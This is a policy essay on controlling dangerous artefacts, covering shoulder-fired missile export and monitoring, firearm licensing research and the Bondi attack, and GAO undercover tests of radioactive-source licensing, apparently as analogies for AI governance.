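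A single missile can kill everyone on an aircraft. In February 1979 guerrillas in Rhodesia shot down an airliner, killing all 59 people on board. By the early 1990s the US State Department had identified at least 25 attacks on civil aircraft, with more than 500 deaths, and it later reported a toll above 800. In 2002 attackers near Mombasa fired two missiles at an Israeli airliner carrying about 270 people, and both missed. Most attacks have taken place in or near war zones. The toll is low for a weapon with thousands of copies outside government control, which suggests that getting a missile is only part of what an attacker needs.

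### Rules for sellers and buyers

The main international rules come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of more than 40 states that coordinate their arms export controls. In its *Elements for Export Controls of Man-Portable Air Defence Systems (MANPADS)* (2003), members affirmed that they apply "strict national controls" to these exports. They agreed to sell only to governments or their authorised agents, and to consider first whether the buyer could keep the missiles safe.

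The buyer's army is expected to record the serial numbers when a shipment arrives, count the missiles every month, guard the stores around the clock and let nobody enter alone. Where the design allows, it should store missiles and gripstocks at separate sites, far enough apart that a thief who breaks into one cannot easily reach the other. Separate storage is a cheap substitute for a lock because either part is of little use alone, but it works only as long as somebody keeps the parts separate.

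No central body enforces these rules. Each member applies them through its own law, and several countries that make such missiles, including China, Iran, North Korea and Pakistan, are outside the group. The rules also rely on governments being responsible holders. In September 1973 Italian police raided a flat near Rome's main airport and found two missiles on the balcony, ready for use against an Israeli airliner. According to Small Arms Survey, Muammar Qaddafi's Libyan government had reportedly supplied them. Storage rules would not have prevented this, because the government that lawfully held the missiles chose to supply them.

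### Counting American missiles in Ukraine

The United States goes further than most exporters and checks its most sensitive weapons after delivery, a practice called end-use monitoring. In peacetime, American staff must count each item by serial number within 90 days of its arrival and once a year after that. They also inspect the buyer's storage sites. These weapons include the Stinger, the American shoulder-fired missile. Ukraine had received more than 1,600 Stinger systems by the time Task & Purpose reported on the programme.

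Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 disrupted this system just as deliveries grew. The Americans evacuated most of their embassy staff and suspended inspections. When inspections resumed, the Americans had few staff and could not safely visit the front, where many weapons went within days of arriving. The US Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) found that counts were overdue in June 2023 for $1.005 billion of the $1.699 billion in closely monitored weapons. Monitoring of gripstocks was especially poor. In February 2023 the central database was missing more than half of those sent to Ukraine, and staff entered some of them 7 to 15 months after delivery. Defense One's *More than $1 billion in high-tech military aid sent to Ukraine* (2024) reported that neither American nor Ukrainian personnel had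 counted any of the 68 gripstocks in the auditors' sample.

A weapon whose count is overdue is not necessarily missing, and the auditors did not examine whether anyone had diverted weapons. The DoD Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) found that the overdue share had fallen from 60 per cent to 12 per cent in the year to May 2024, although the total value had risen to $2.61 billion.

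The improvement came mostly because the Ukrainian army had begun to send the Americans an inventory every quarter, so the monitors now rely heavily on the army's own account. Part of the improvement came from removing weapons that Ukrainian units reported as fired, lost or destroyed. The auditors thought that soldiers had probably fired many of the missiles that nobody had ever counted, which is plausible but hard to confirm. Units had also written off 421 items that later turned up in their stores. Of the monitored weapons that other countries had passed on to Ukraine, 30 per cent had no inventory data.

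The most recent official position is that the US military has identified no credible evidence of illicit diversion or misuse, according to the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve's *Operation Atlantic Resolve Including U.S. Government Activities Related to Ukraine* (2026), which covers April to June 2026. Records with gaps can't prove that nothing leaked, but serial numbers would make a stolen Stinger traceable if it surfaced elsewhere, so more than four years without a confirmed case is some evidence against leakage. However, the Americans do not count capture on the battlefield as diversion, even though a captured missile has also passed to a holder outside their control.

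Monitoring also slipped in Israel, which had a much stronger state and no invading army close to its capital. *Over 13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (Defense News, 2025) reports that the Pentagon had records for 44 per cent of the closely monitored items there in November 2024, down from 69 per cent before the Gaza war. Investigators blamed staff shortages as well as wartime conditions. End-use monitoring is weakest during wars, when deliveries are largest and theft is easiest. Even so, Ukraine's government survived, wanted more weapons and had good reason to cooperate.

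### Libya in 2011

In Libya, the government that held the missiles collapsed. Rebels overran depots in the east in early 2011, and looting spread as Qaddafi's forces retreated. Photographs from that year show launch tubes lying among rubbish and fighters carrying missiles without launchers. One man held his tube upside down and aimed it at ground troops.

Nobody knew how many missiles Libya had held. An American general told Congress in April 2011 that the country had had as many as 20,000 "of these types of weapons", but officials later explained that he was counting major components, such as missiles and gripstocks, rather than complete weapons. Small Arms Survey obtained a better figure from a contractor's survey of more than 80 storage sites, which found records of shipments containing 17,546 missiles. A United Nations count found 18,156. Both figures count what Libya had imported over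 about four decades, so they overstate what was left in 2011. Libya had used some missiles in training and combat, passed others on, and lost more when NATO bombed dozens of depots.

American and Libyan teams secured about 5,000 missiles and components. Andrew Shapiro, the US official in charge of the effort, said that thousands more had been destroyed in the bombing, according to Agence France-Presse's *5,000 surface-to-air missiles secured in Libya* (2011). But he could not say how many were still missing. In a speech reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *On the Hunt for MANPADS in Libya*, he said officials "don't know and probably never will" know how many Qaddafi had stockpiled. In 2013 a British official put the number unaccounted for at between 3,000 and 12,000, a range that reflects Libya's poor records more than the size of the danger.

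By early 2015 there were reports of Libyan missiles in at least nine countries or territories, from Algeria and Mali to Gaza and Syria, but many relied on unnamed officials. UN investigators got stronger evidence by comparing the lot and serial numbers on recovered launch tubes with those of known shipments to Libya. This confirmed matches in Lebanon, Mali, Tunisia and the Central African Republic. The numbers remained useful after the army that should have kept the inventory had gone, but only for tracing where a missile had come from.

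Most of the missing missiles probably stayed in Libya. In early 2014 the UN investigators reported that thousands were in the arsenals of armed groups with weak or no links to the national authorities. These groups often guarded the missiles, but no authority could set conditions for holding them. Later that year an Islamist group seized launch tubes from a military base in Benghazi, so even the recovered stocks were not secure. When the Soviet Union broke up, Russia could take over its nuclear weapons, but Libya had no single successor that could take over the missiles.

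The main weakness that the missiles reveal in the argument for controlling holders is that a weapon can outlast the government that holds it. Libya bought nearly all of its missiles between 1973 and 1986, so they were at least 25 years old when the government fell. Anyone who approves a sale of such a durable weapon is in effect predicting what the buyer's government will be like decades later. Storing the weapons in a few state depots helps prevent ordinary theft, but it also lets one political collapse release thousands of them at once.

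The feared wave of attacks did not follow. By 2015 Small Arms Survey had found that the looted missiles had "little discernible effect" on illicit use in the region. The reason is unclear, but many looters lacked gripstocks or training, the missiles were old, and militias may have preferred to keep them for their own wars. Small Arms Survey was more worried about newer missiles from nearby conflicts.

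### Buying missiles back

Governments that have lost a missile can try to buy it back. The best-known attempt followed the Soviet war in Afghanistan. The CIA had given Afghan fighters more than 2,000 Stingers from 1986 onwards, and in the 1990s it spent tens of millions of dollars trying to recover those left over, reportedly offering around $100,000 or more for each. Pentagon auditors recently valued a Stinger missile at about $49,000. By most accounts the agency recovered several hundred, but roughly 600 were still missing in the mid-1990s.

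Buying missiles works only with holders who would rather have the money. A photograph in Small Arms Survey's *Locking onto Target* (2005) shows Taliban soldiers with Stingers around a hijacked Indian airliner at Kandahar in December 1999, so some missiles had clearly remained with people who wanted to keep them. Other holders also learn from a high price what a missile is worth, and the price attracts sellers with broken ones. American officials still seem to have considered the method again. The Federation of American Scientists' *MANPADS News Archive* lists a Bloomberg report from August 2011 that the United States might buy looted Libyan missiles on Mali's black market.

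Destroying surplus missiles is far easier while a government still has them. By 2006 Bosnia-Herzegovina had destroyed nearly 6,000 and Hungary 1,540, according to testimony to Congress by the US official then responsible for the programme (Hillen, 2006). By 2012 the US had worked with more than 30 countries to destroy nearly 33,000, according to the US broadcaster VOA. That is more than six times the number of missiles and components secured in Libya, and destroyed missiles cannot be stolen or sold. But a government may later regret destroying them. Ukraine was due to start destroying at least 1,000 of its missiles in 2006, and in 2022 it urgently needed Stingers from other countries.

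### How far ageing limits the danger

Missiles eventually become unusable because their batteries lose charge, their propellant degrades and their electronics corrode. Mine-clearance workers in Libya found missiles from the 1970s, and experts told WBUR (2011) that some of the country's stock might be too decayed to use. *MANPADS on the Loose* (Zuckerman, 2012) also named short battery life as a weakness. If age alone made old missiles harmless, governments could wait for the problem to disappear.

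The evidence for that is mixed. The Mombasa missiles were more than 20 years old and still flew, though they missed. In 2022 Germany considered sending Ukraine about 2,700 missiles inherited from East Germany. The German press reported that at least 700 no longer worked, so most might still have been usable after three decades in government storage. Missiles from a looted depot in the desert would probably have fared worse.

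An army will discard a missile that fails half the time, because its soldiers' lives depend on it, but a terrorist may accept those odds and try again. If only one in ten of Libya's missing missiles still worked, that would leave between 300 and 1,200 on the British estimate. Ageing therefore reduces the number of missiles that can do harm, but it doesn't let us set a date after which airports no longer need to guard against them.

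### Why missiles have no locks

Age disables missiles slowly and unpredictably, so designers could try to build in a way to disable them. Under the Wassenaar rules, producers should add launch controls to newly designed missiles once the technology is available, provided the controls do not make the weapon less effective for its lawful user. During the Syrian civil war some analysts suggested giving rebels missiles that would stop working after a set date or outside a set area. No such missile is known to have entered general service, and governments have published little about any trials.

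The likely reasons are practical. A soldier under air attack has very little time, so a lock that sometimes jams could cause more deaths than it prevents. Buyers would also worry that the seller could switch off their air defences. A thief may have years to try to remove the lock. And locks on new missiles would not secure the hundreds of thousands already in storage.

A short-lived part that only the manufacturer can replace might be more promising than a code. It would control the missile through an input it needs, much as a limit on ammunition would for a gun, and a fallen government's missiles would stop working unless somebody supplied new parts. But an honest buyer would depend on its supplier throughout a long war, and could avoid that by buying from a country that sold missiles without the restriction.

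## Firearms: licensing millions of holders

Governments are almost the only lawful owners of shoulder-fired missiles, but private citizens own most guns. Small Arms Survey's *Global Firearms Holdings* estimates that the world had just over one billion firearms in 2017. Civilians held 857 million of them, up from 650 million in 2006, while armed forces held 133 million and police forces 23 million. These figures are rough because Small Arms Survey had registration data for only 133 countries and territories, and much private ownership is hidden. People who compare AI to guns rather than nuclear weapons have in mind a world like this, where central custody is out of the question and a government can at most decide who may own a gun.

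### How a licence works

The Australian state of New South Wales has one of the stricter licensing systems. The police check applicants' backgrounds and decide whether each is a "fit and proper person". Applicants must also give a genuine reason for wanting a gun, such as hunting, target shooting or farm work, and self-defence does not count. Once licensed, they need a separate permit to buy each gun and must wait 28 days for the first, according to The Independent's *Bondi gunman had ‘no incidents’ with his firearms licence*.

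The police record each gun against its owner's licence, and the owner has to keep it locked away. The licence expires after a few years unless he renews it. If he commits a violent offence or a court orders him to stay away from his family, the police can cancel the licence and collect the guns, and they know from the register how many to look for. The register also discourages diversion, because an owner who sells a gun to a criminal will have to explain where it went.

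US federal law does not require a licence to own a gun. Licensed dealers must run a background check on each buyer, but in many states private sellers need not. Some states require buyers to get a permit first. County Health Rankings' *Firearm licensing laws* notes that some of these states also require safety training, a test or periodic renewal. Because states have adopted and dropped such laws at different times, researchers can compare what happened after each change.

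### Connecticut and Missouri

The most studied changes in handgun licensing took place in Connecticut and Missouri. In 1995 Connecticut began to require a permit to buy a handgun, with a background check, a safety course and a minimum age of 21. In 2007 Missouri repealed its law requiring handgun buyers to get a permit from the county sheriff.

Nobody can observe Connecticut without its law, so researchers often build a substitute, known as a synthetic control. They mix other states in fixed proportions until the death rate of the mixture closely follows Connecticut's in the years before the change. The mixture's later death rate then serves as an estimate of what would have happened without the law:

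effect = Connecticut's actual rate − (w₁ × rate in state 1 + w₂ × rate in state 2 + …)

The weights, w, are never negative and add up to one. If Connecticut had 3 gun homicides per 100,000 people and the mixture had 5, the estimated reduction would be 2, or 40 per cent. To see whether luck could explain such a gap, researchers repeat the calculation for each of the other states as if it had passed the law. With 39 other states, Connecticut would have the largest gap by luck about one time in 40.

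Degli Esposti, Wiebe and colleagues (2022) reviewed 17 synthetic control studies in *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*. In one of them, Rudolph and colleagues used data up to 2005 and estimated that Connecticut's licensing law cut gun homicides by 40 per cent. Crifasi and colleagues estimated that gun suicides fell by 15 per cent in Connecticut and rose by 16 per cent in Missouri after that state repealed its licensing law. The rise was about 22 per cent among people aged 19 to 24, according to *Association of Changes in Missouri Firearm Laws*.

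Hospital records show a similar pattern. *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* found that admissions for gun injuries rose by 35.7 per cent after Missouri repealed handgun purchaser licensing and fell by 32.3 per cent after Maryland adopted it in 2013. It found no effect in Michigan, which had dropped its permit requirement only for purchases from licensed dealers, who still had to run federal background checks.

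Critics have good reasons to doubt the exact numbers. Rhode Island made up most of the synthetic Connecticut, so a few unusual years in one small state could distort the estimate. When McCourt and colleagues followed Connecticut to 2017, they estimated a smaller reduction in gun homicides, about 28 per cent. That is still a large effect, but it suggests that the original estimate of 40 per cent was too high.

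Missouri's results are harder to interpret because the method assumes that no other gun law changes during the study. The bill that repealed the permit requirement also widened the right to use deadly force in self-defence, and the state lowered the minimum age for carrying a concealed weapon in 2011 and 2014. A different statistical method confirmed the fall in Connecticut's gun suicides but not the rise in Missouri's. The research community is also small, and Degli Esposti and colleagues note that one academic co-authored seven of the 17 studies.

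*Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* depends less on any single state. It covers 1976 to 2022 and compares each state with itself over time. In its results, permit laws are associated with an 18.3 per cent lower rate of gun homicide. The paper includes the caveat that causation could run the other way, if states where gun homicide is already falling are more likely to pass such laws. This is less of a concern for the Connecticut studies, which match the trend in gun homicide before the law.

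Background checks without a permit requirement have a weaker record. Gun deaths did not change significantly after California extended its checks in 1991, or after Indiana and Tennessee repealed theirs in 1998. One plausible explanation is that buyers must deal with the authorities in person to get a permit before they buy a gun, and private sellers can ask to see it. Someone buying on a criminal's behalf may be less willing to apply to the authorities in person than to fill in a form at a shop counter.

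### What RAND concludes, and what gun-rights groups reply

RAND (2026), a US research organisation, published the fifth and final edition of its review of gun laws in January, covering 18 types of policy and 207 studies. RAND is now more confident that permit laws may reduce homicides. It rates the evidence for each effect as inconclusive, limited, moderate or supportive, the highest rating. *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) summarises most of the current ratings.

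| Law | Effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Storage rules that keep guns from children | Fewer gun suicides, accidental shootings and gun homicides among the young | Supportive |
| Higher minimum age to buy | Fewer gun suicides among the young | Supportive |
| Waiting periods | Fewer gun suicides and total homicides | Moderate |
| Background checks by dealers | Fewer gun homicides | Moderate |
| Permit to purchase | Fewer gun homicides, total homicides and mass shootings | Limited |
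| Bans on assault weapons | Any change in homicides or mass shootings | Inconclusive |
| Permits to carry for anyone who meets basic criteria | More homicides and violent crime | Supportive |

Degli Esposti and colleagues call the evidence for licensing compelling, so the other review's description of it as "limited" looks grudging. Both reviews drew on many of the same studies, so the disagreement is probably about how far to generalise from a handful of states.

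The National Rifle Association's lobbying arm is much more sceptical. NRA-ILA's *Virginia Legislature Moves Semi-Auto and Magazine Ban* (2026) calls most gun-control research junk and objects that a foundation favouring gun control funds RAND's work. It stresses that RAND still found the evidence on assault weapon bans inconclusive. It also cites a government-funded study of the 1994–2004 federal ban, which concluded that any effect of renewing the ban might be too small to measure reliably.

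RAND does receive funding from Arnold Ventures. But a reviewer slanting the results would be unlikely to have given such bans its lowest rating, and NRA-ILA accepts RAND's judgements when it finds them useful. The point about bans is fair, because rifles of all kinds account for a small share of American murders, but it has little bearing on licensing, which in Connecticut and Missouri applied to handguns.

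A gun law may work even if the evidence for it is rated inconclusive. RAND's *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* explains that researchers have only 50 states to compare, and that gun homicides and mass shootings are statistically rare, so a real effect can easily go undetected. Common statistical models in this field also produce many false positives, which gives supporters of gun control reason for caution too. The effects may be clearer for whole systems of laws than for single laws. The Trace (2024) reported a RAND study in which states with the most restrictive gun laws had a firearm death rate 20 per cent lower than those with the most permissive.

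### Australia's reform of 1996

In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people in Tasmania. The Australian government and the states then agreed to ban nearly all rapid-fire rifles, require a genuine reason for every licence, register all guns and buy back the banned ones. Owners handed in about 650,000 guns.

Bartos and colleagues compared Australia with a synthetic control drawn from 28 other countries, using data from 1967 to 2007. They found a significant fall in homicide after the 1996 reform but not in suicide. They ran the same test on road deaths, which a gun law should not affect, to check that the method wasn't picking up a general improvement in safety. Researchers using other methods have instead found a clear fall in gun suicides and a less certain one in homicides. Gun deaths were already falling before 1996, and because the reform's measures took effect together, nobody can separate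 the effect of licensing from that of the buy-back.

The record on massacres is more striking. Australia had 13 shootings that killed at least five victims in the 18 years up to 1996, and then none for 22 years. New Zealand, which had kept looser laws, also went many years without one, as sceptics used to point out, until a man with a New Zealand gun licence murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019.

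Australia's 1996 firearms agreement called for fresh checks whenever a licence holder wanted another gun, but governments later relaxed that rule. Australians now lawfully own about 4 million guns, 25 per cent more than in 1996, though about half as many people own them.

### The Bondi Beach attack

Police say Sajid Akram and his son Naveed shot dead 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach in Sydney on 14 December 2025. Police killed the father at the scene. The son faces 15 counts of murder and a terrorism charge, and had not entered a plea when The Irish Times published *Inquiry into Bondi Beach attack and anti-Semitism recommends gun reforms* in April 2026.

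Sajid Akram owned his six rifles and shotguns legally. He held a Category AB licence, which covers guns for target shooting and recreational hunting, and he belonged to a gun club. The law set no limit on how many such guns he could own, as Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *The Laws that Apply to Firearm Ownership in New South Wales* explains.

The police first said he had held the licence since 2015, then corrected themselves. The Nightly's *Bondi shooting* reports that his first application lapsed in 2016 because he never had the required photograph taken. He applied again in 2020 and received the licence in 2023. AP (2025) reported that the state premier, Chris Minns, blamed the long wait on a bureaucratic mishap and said it had nothing to do with suspicion.

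Perhaps the authorities should have been suspicious. *Bondi Beach killers were in terrorist hot spot two weeks before massacre* (Patrick and Greene, 2025) reported that a security agency had investigated the son for links to Islamic extremists before the father got his licence. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agency had found no sign of a continuing threat. A check on the applicant's own record can easily miss a danger from someone he lives with.

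New South Wales acted first. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that a bill of 22 December would restrict licences to Australian citizens and limit recreational shooters to four guns each. The state parliament passed it within days. In January 2026 the federal parliament passed a law that provided for a national buy-back and allowed background checks to use intelligence. The federal government also wanted every state to limit the number of guns and review existing licences periodically.

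The citizenship rule would have excluded Sajid Akram, an Indian citizen with permanent residence, but not his Australian-born son. It also excludes many harmless residents. The four-gun limit would still have allowed the family two guns per attacker. Using intelligence in the checks seems more relevant, provided the agencies have useful information and pass it on.

In April 2026 a royal commission recommended that governments prioritise the buy-back and consistent national gun laws. The Straits Times' *Initial Australian inquiry into Bondi Beach shooting calls for counter-terrorism reforms* reported the commission's finding that existing law had not hindered the security agencies in preventing or responding to the attack. Some states refused to share the cost of the buy-back, and NRA-ILA prematurely called it an "extinct policy". New South Wales then agreed to start its own scheme in November,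 according to CNA's *Australian state to start gun buyback spurred by Bondi attack* (2026). By then some politicians were trying to repeal the new restrictions, which a survivor of the attack defended at a hearing, according to The Queenslander's *‘Something has failed’* (2026).

The argument over costs reflects a weakness in the Australian system, which has a national agreement but leaves the states to license owners. The United States has the same problem, but much worse. Criminals in strict states often get guns from laxer states nearby. *Association of State-Level Firearm-Related Deaths With Firearm Laws in Neighboring States* linked a state's permit laws to fewer gun deaths both in that state and in neighboring ones. Other differences between the states it compared could explain part of the link, but the direction is what one would expect if people carry guns across state lines. Central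 rules work best when they cover the whole area in which people can easily move the artefact.

### Whether armed citizens deter crime

Licensing is based on the idea that everyone is safer when gun owners are fewer and better chosen. Many Americans believe roughly the opposite, that criminals will hesitate if they can't tell which strangers are armed. In 1997 the economists John Lott and David Mustard offered statistical support for this view, reporting that violent crime fell after states made it easier to carry a concealed gun.

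Other researchers found that the result changed with small adjustments to the model or a few more years of data. In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that the evidence did not show whether such laws raised or lowered crime. Since then the evidence has turned against Lott and Mustard, and RAND now gives its highest rating to the finding that these laws increase homicide and violent crime. Gius, however, used synthetic controls for eight states and found an increase in only one, New Mexico, although a conventional comparison of the same states showed an overall rise.

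Most American states have since gone further and let gun owners carry without a permit. In *Guns in Public*, Parker describes her July 2026 study of eleven states that did so between 2015 and 2019. Using monthly figures from thousands of police agencies, she estimated that violent crime rose by about 7 per cent and gun assaults by about 12 per cent in the year after the change. Assaults with other weapons did not change significantly, so a general crime wave is an unlikely explanation.

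The increase began after legislators passed the laws but before they took effect. Parker thinks that gun owners started carrying early, which is plausible, though something else may have caused the rise. She also cautions that the states she studied are less urban than average and that one year is a short time. *Deregulation of public civilian gun carrying and violent crimes*, which covers 1981 to 2019, found more gun assaults in states that had dropped a requirement for live firearm training along with the permit, so the conditions attached to a permit may matter as well as the permit itself.

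The best current evidence is against the claim that arming more citizens protects the public. Some people do stop attackers with guns, though research on defensive use is thin. More carrying also means more guns left in cars, where thieves can take them, so arming citizens may supply guns to the criminals it is meant to deter.

### Locks, marked cartridges and ammunition

Engineers have built guns that fire only when they detect an authorised user's fingerprint or a device the user wears. In 2002 New Jersey passed a law that gave its dealers three years to switch to selling only such handguns once any went on sale in the country. The law backfired because gun owners elsewhere threatened to boycott shops that stocked the first models, since one sale could trigger the ban. In 2019 New Jersey replaced the rule with a requirement that dealers offer at least one approved model. By then a security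 researcher had defeated the best-known design with about $15 of equipment.

These guns could still prevent some deaths, mainly when a child or a thief picks one up. They would not have prevented the Bondi attack, because the father was the authorised user and could have authorised his son. An ordinary locked cabinet gives much of the same protection for far less money, and the storage laws that already have RAND's highest rating rely on one.

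A pistol can be built to stamp a tiny code on each cartridge case as it fires, so that police who find the case can identify the gun. California passed a law in 2007 requiring this of new pistol models and began to apply it in 2013. Manufacturers responded by selling only their old models there. The code would in any case lead only to the gun's first recorded buyer, and a thief could remove the part that stamps it.

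As with locks on missiles, neither technology would affect the guns already in circulation. Policy could instead target ammunition, which shooters use up. RAND's *Gun Policy Expert-Opinion Tool* describes a 25 per cent tax on it. But that would fall mainly on target shooters, who may fire thousands of rounds a year, because a murderer needs only a few. Cartridges also last for decades if kept dry, and many hobbyists assemble their own.

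California has required background checks on ammunition buyers since 2019. In the early years, shops turned away far more people because their records did not match than because the law barred them from having a gun. A federal appeals panel ruled the checks unconstitutional in July 2025, but the full court later agreed to rehear the case. Switzerland has had an easier time with a narrower rule. Since 2007, most of its conscripts have kept their army rifles at home without army ammunition, which the state could arrange because it supplied that ammunition.

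### Guns without a licensed seller

Most licensing systems rely on sellers to ask for the licence. People who make a gun at home, from a kit of parts or with a 3D printer, can avoid that step, and the gun usually has no serial number. American police asked the federal government to trace about 1,600 such guns in 2017, more than 19,000 in 2021 and about 27,500 in 2023. Some of the increase may reflect better reporting. Home-made guns are still a small minority of those that police recover, but attempts to trace them nearly always fail.

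Kits were the easier part of the problem because companies sell them. In 2022 the federal firearms agency issued a rule that treated many kits as guns, so sellers needed a licence and had to add serial numbers and check buyers. The Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in March 2025, in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that at least some kits are close enough to a finished weapon to fall under the Gun Control Act of 1968. The court did not decide which other products the act covers, so makers of less complete kits can still argue that the rule doesn't cover theirs.

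A 3D-printed gun may have no seller. Its maker needs a design file, which can come from a stranger abroad, and a printer, which millions of people own for other reasons. In October 2025 California widened the liability of people and companies that help others make guns illegally, including by sharing the files. In 2026 legislators in New York, Washington state and California considered requiring printers to detect and block gun parts. NRA-ILA complains that such rules target a neutral technology and its innocent users. The rules would also be technically difficult to enforce, because a printer would have to recognise a gun part from its shape, and an owner has plenty of time at home to replace the printer's software.

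Skill and reliability still limit home-made guns. In Halle, Germany, in 2019, a man attacked a synagogue with home-made weapons that jammed repeatedly. He failed to get in and killed two people nearby. But in July 2022 another man killed the former Japanese prime minister Shinzo Abe with a gun he had made. Japan has some of the world's strictest gun licensing and usually only a handful of gun deaths a year.

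### How much licensing achieves

Suppose a state without a permit law has 200 gun homicides a year. If a permit law reduced them by 18 to 28 per cent, in line with the national study and the longer Connecticut one, it would prevent 36 to 56 deaths a year and leave 144 to 164. That is a large benefit from a rule that lets most people keep their guns, and it does not depend on identifying the next killer. The law works through many small obstacles, such as a sale that falls through or a delay for a suicidal young man.

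A patient applicant with a clean record can get past all of those obstacles, as Sajid Akram did. To refuse more people like him, police would also have to refuse many more who would never hurt anyone, and they would still miss some. Licensing therefore lowers the rate of harm, but a government that adopts it has to expect that a licensed owner will sometimes commit murder.

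## Radioactive sources: when a licence is easy to obtain or forge

Gun licensing works only if officials examine the applicant and sellers can tell a real licence from a fake. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has run undercover tests of licensing for radioactive materials by posing as companies that did not exist. It tested both officials and sellers in 2007 and 2016, and only sellers in 2022. Radioactive materials should be easier to license than guns because the lawful holders are mostly organisations and number only in the thousands. They also have good reason to come forward, since they need a supplier and a way to dispose of old material.

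Most of the radioactive material that licensees hold is in sealed sources, which are small amounts of material inside metal capsules that stop it from leaking. Most capsules are no larger than an adult's fingernail, according to the *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Hospitals use sources to treat cancer, factories use them to sterilise instruments and find flaws in welds, and drilling firms lower them into wells to study the rock.

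The IAEA sorts sources into five categories by comparing each one's activity, the rate at which its atoms decay, with the activity that could permanently injure someone who mishandled it:

danger ratio = activity of the source ÷ activity that could cause permanent injury

| Category | Danger ratio | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 or more | Blood irradiators, some cancer treatment machines |
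| 2 | 10 to 1,000 | Portable devices for inspecting welds |
| 3 | 1 to 10 | Fixed factory gauges, well logging |
| 4 | 0.01 to 1 | Portable moisture gauges |
| 5 | Below 0.01 | Small laboratory instruments |

The ratios of separate sources are added together, so someone who buys two category 3 sources, each with a ratio of 9, has a total of 18, which is a category 2 quantity.

The United States has about 80,000 category 1 and 2 quantities of radioactive material in use, according to NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026). The NRC recorded 4,512 incidents with nuclear materials between 2011 and 2020, but that figure includes leaks and overexposures as well as losses and thefts. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) gives a more relevant count of 34 cases of theft, sabotage or vandalism involving high-risk material since 1990. In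 one case, in April 2019, a technician in Arizona stole three weld-inspection devices from his workplace. According to a court filing, he meant to release the material at a shopping mall. Police arrested him after a two-hour standoff.

### A signal that shielding can hide

Radioactive sources emit radiation all the time, even when nobody is using them, and a detector can pick it up. In January 2023 a capsule 8 millimetres long fell from a lorry somewhere along a 1,400-kilometre route in Western Australia. About a week after the search began, teams driving the route found it beside the road with radiation detectors, which could not have located an inert object such as a bullet.

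The signal has a short range, however. Its intensity falls with the square of the distance, so a detector ten metres away receives a hundredth of what it would at one metre. Heavy shielding blocks much of the rest, and lawful devices have shielding to protect their operators. A thief who takes the whole device takes the shielding too, and the source is easiest to detect after someone removes the shielding, when people are already in danger.

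That happened in the Brazilian city of Goiânia. A radiotherapy clinic moved out of its building around 1985 and left behind a treatment machine containing caesium-137. It did not tell the licensing authority, although its licence required it to. In September 1987 two men looking for scrap metal removed the part that held the source and broke open the capsule. They sold it to a scrapyard, whose owner admired the blue glow of the powder inside and shared it with relatives and friends. The owner's wife noticed people around her falling ill, and about two weeks after the theft she took what was left of the source to a health office by bus. A physicist with a borrowed detector soon recognised the danger. Four people died, including a six-year-old girl. Officials examined about 112,000 people and found 249 contaminated.

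Nobody in Goiânia intended harm, so background checks and the threat of prison would not have helped. The authority had licensed a clinic and then lost track of it. Caesium-137 takes 30 years to lose half its activity, so a source can easily outlast the organisation that bought it, much as Libya's missiles outlasted its government. Iridium-192, common in weld inspection, loses half its activity in 74 days, so inspection firms have to keep buying more. Each purchase gives the seller a chance to check that the firm still has a licence.

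### Three undercover tests

In the first test, GAO set up two companies on paper and applied for one licence from the NRC and another from a state regulator. Kutz, Aloise and Cooney (2007) told a Senate subcommittee in *Nuclear Security* that the NRC's examiner asked the company to confirm that it would bring its machines back to its office between jobs. The company had no office, but it confirmed this by fax, and the NRC issued the licence four weeks after the application. The NRC had a list of twelve checks for new applicants, such as searching for the company online. Examiners could skip any check if they saw no reason for suspicion, which largely defeated the checks' purpose of finding such reasons.

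The investigators then altered the licence to remove its limit on quantity and sent copies to two suppliers. Both offered to sell, and one proposed twice as many machines at a volume discount. A representative of one supplier said it checked orders against the limit on the customer's copy of the licence but did not contact the NRC. Together, the machines on offer contained a category 3 quantity of radioactive material, though GAO bought none. When GAO revealed the test, the NRC suspended its licensing programme and then issued extra screening guidance. The state regulator's examiner, by contrast, had insisted on visiting the company before granting a licence, and the investigators withdrew their application.

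By the second test, the NRC was telling its own offices and state regulators to visit all unknown applicants. GAO rented empty premises for three fake companies, did nothing to make them look like working businesses, and applied for licences for sources just below category 2. According to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), officials visited and refused two of the companies, but a state official accepted the third company's assurances and granted it a licence. White (2016) explained on the NRC's blog that the state's licensing staff had skipped some of the required steps. GAO altered this licence too, and sellers agreed to supply sources that together reached category 2.

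The regulators revoked the licence and warned manufacturers. The NRC wrote to 37 state regulators and gave staff more training. In 2019 it clarified which applicants count as unknown and added questions about whether they could keep the material secure.

For the third test, GAO forged a licence instead of applying for one. Two American sellers accepted copies, took payment and each shipped a category 3 quantity. Investigators refused the deliveries, so the material never left the shippers' control. The two purchases showed that someone might assemble a category 2 quantity from smaller orders. The sellers broke no rule by relying on copies, because the NRC required them to verify a licence with a regulator or its online system only for categories 1 and 2. A foreign seller contacted a state regulator, although US rules did not require it to. The regulator recognised the forgery and alerted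 the FBI, and the seller lost the sale.

In all three tests GAO used an altered or forged document, so a call to the office named on the licence would probably have exposed it. The NRC mostly improved how regulators issue licences and did much less about how sellers check them. A seller who looks only at a customer's document cannot be sure it is genuine, and identity checks on AI users have the same problem.

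The tests don't show how often a real criminal would succeed, because GAO made only a few attempts and designed them to find weaknesses. The Arizona technician didn't need a licence, since his employer had one. But the investigators used only public information and modest resources, and they succeeded at least once in every test, during a period when the NRC knew about the problem.

### Why the gap stayed open

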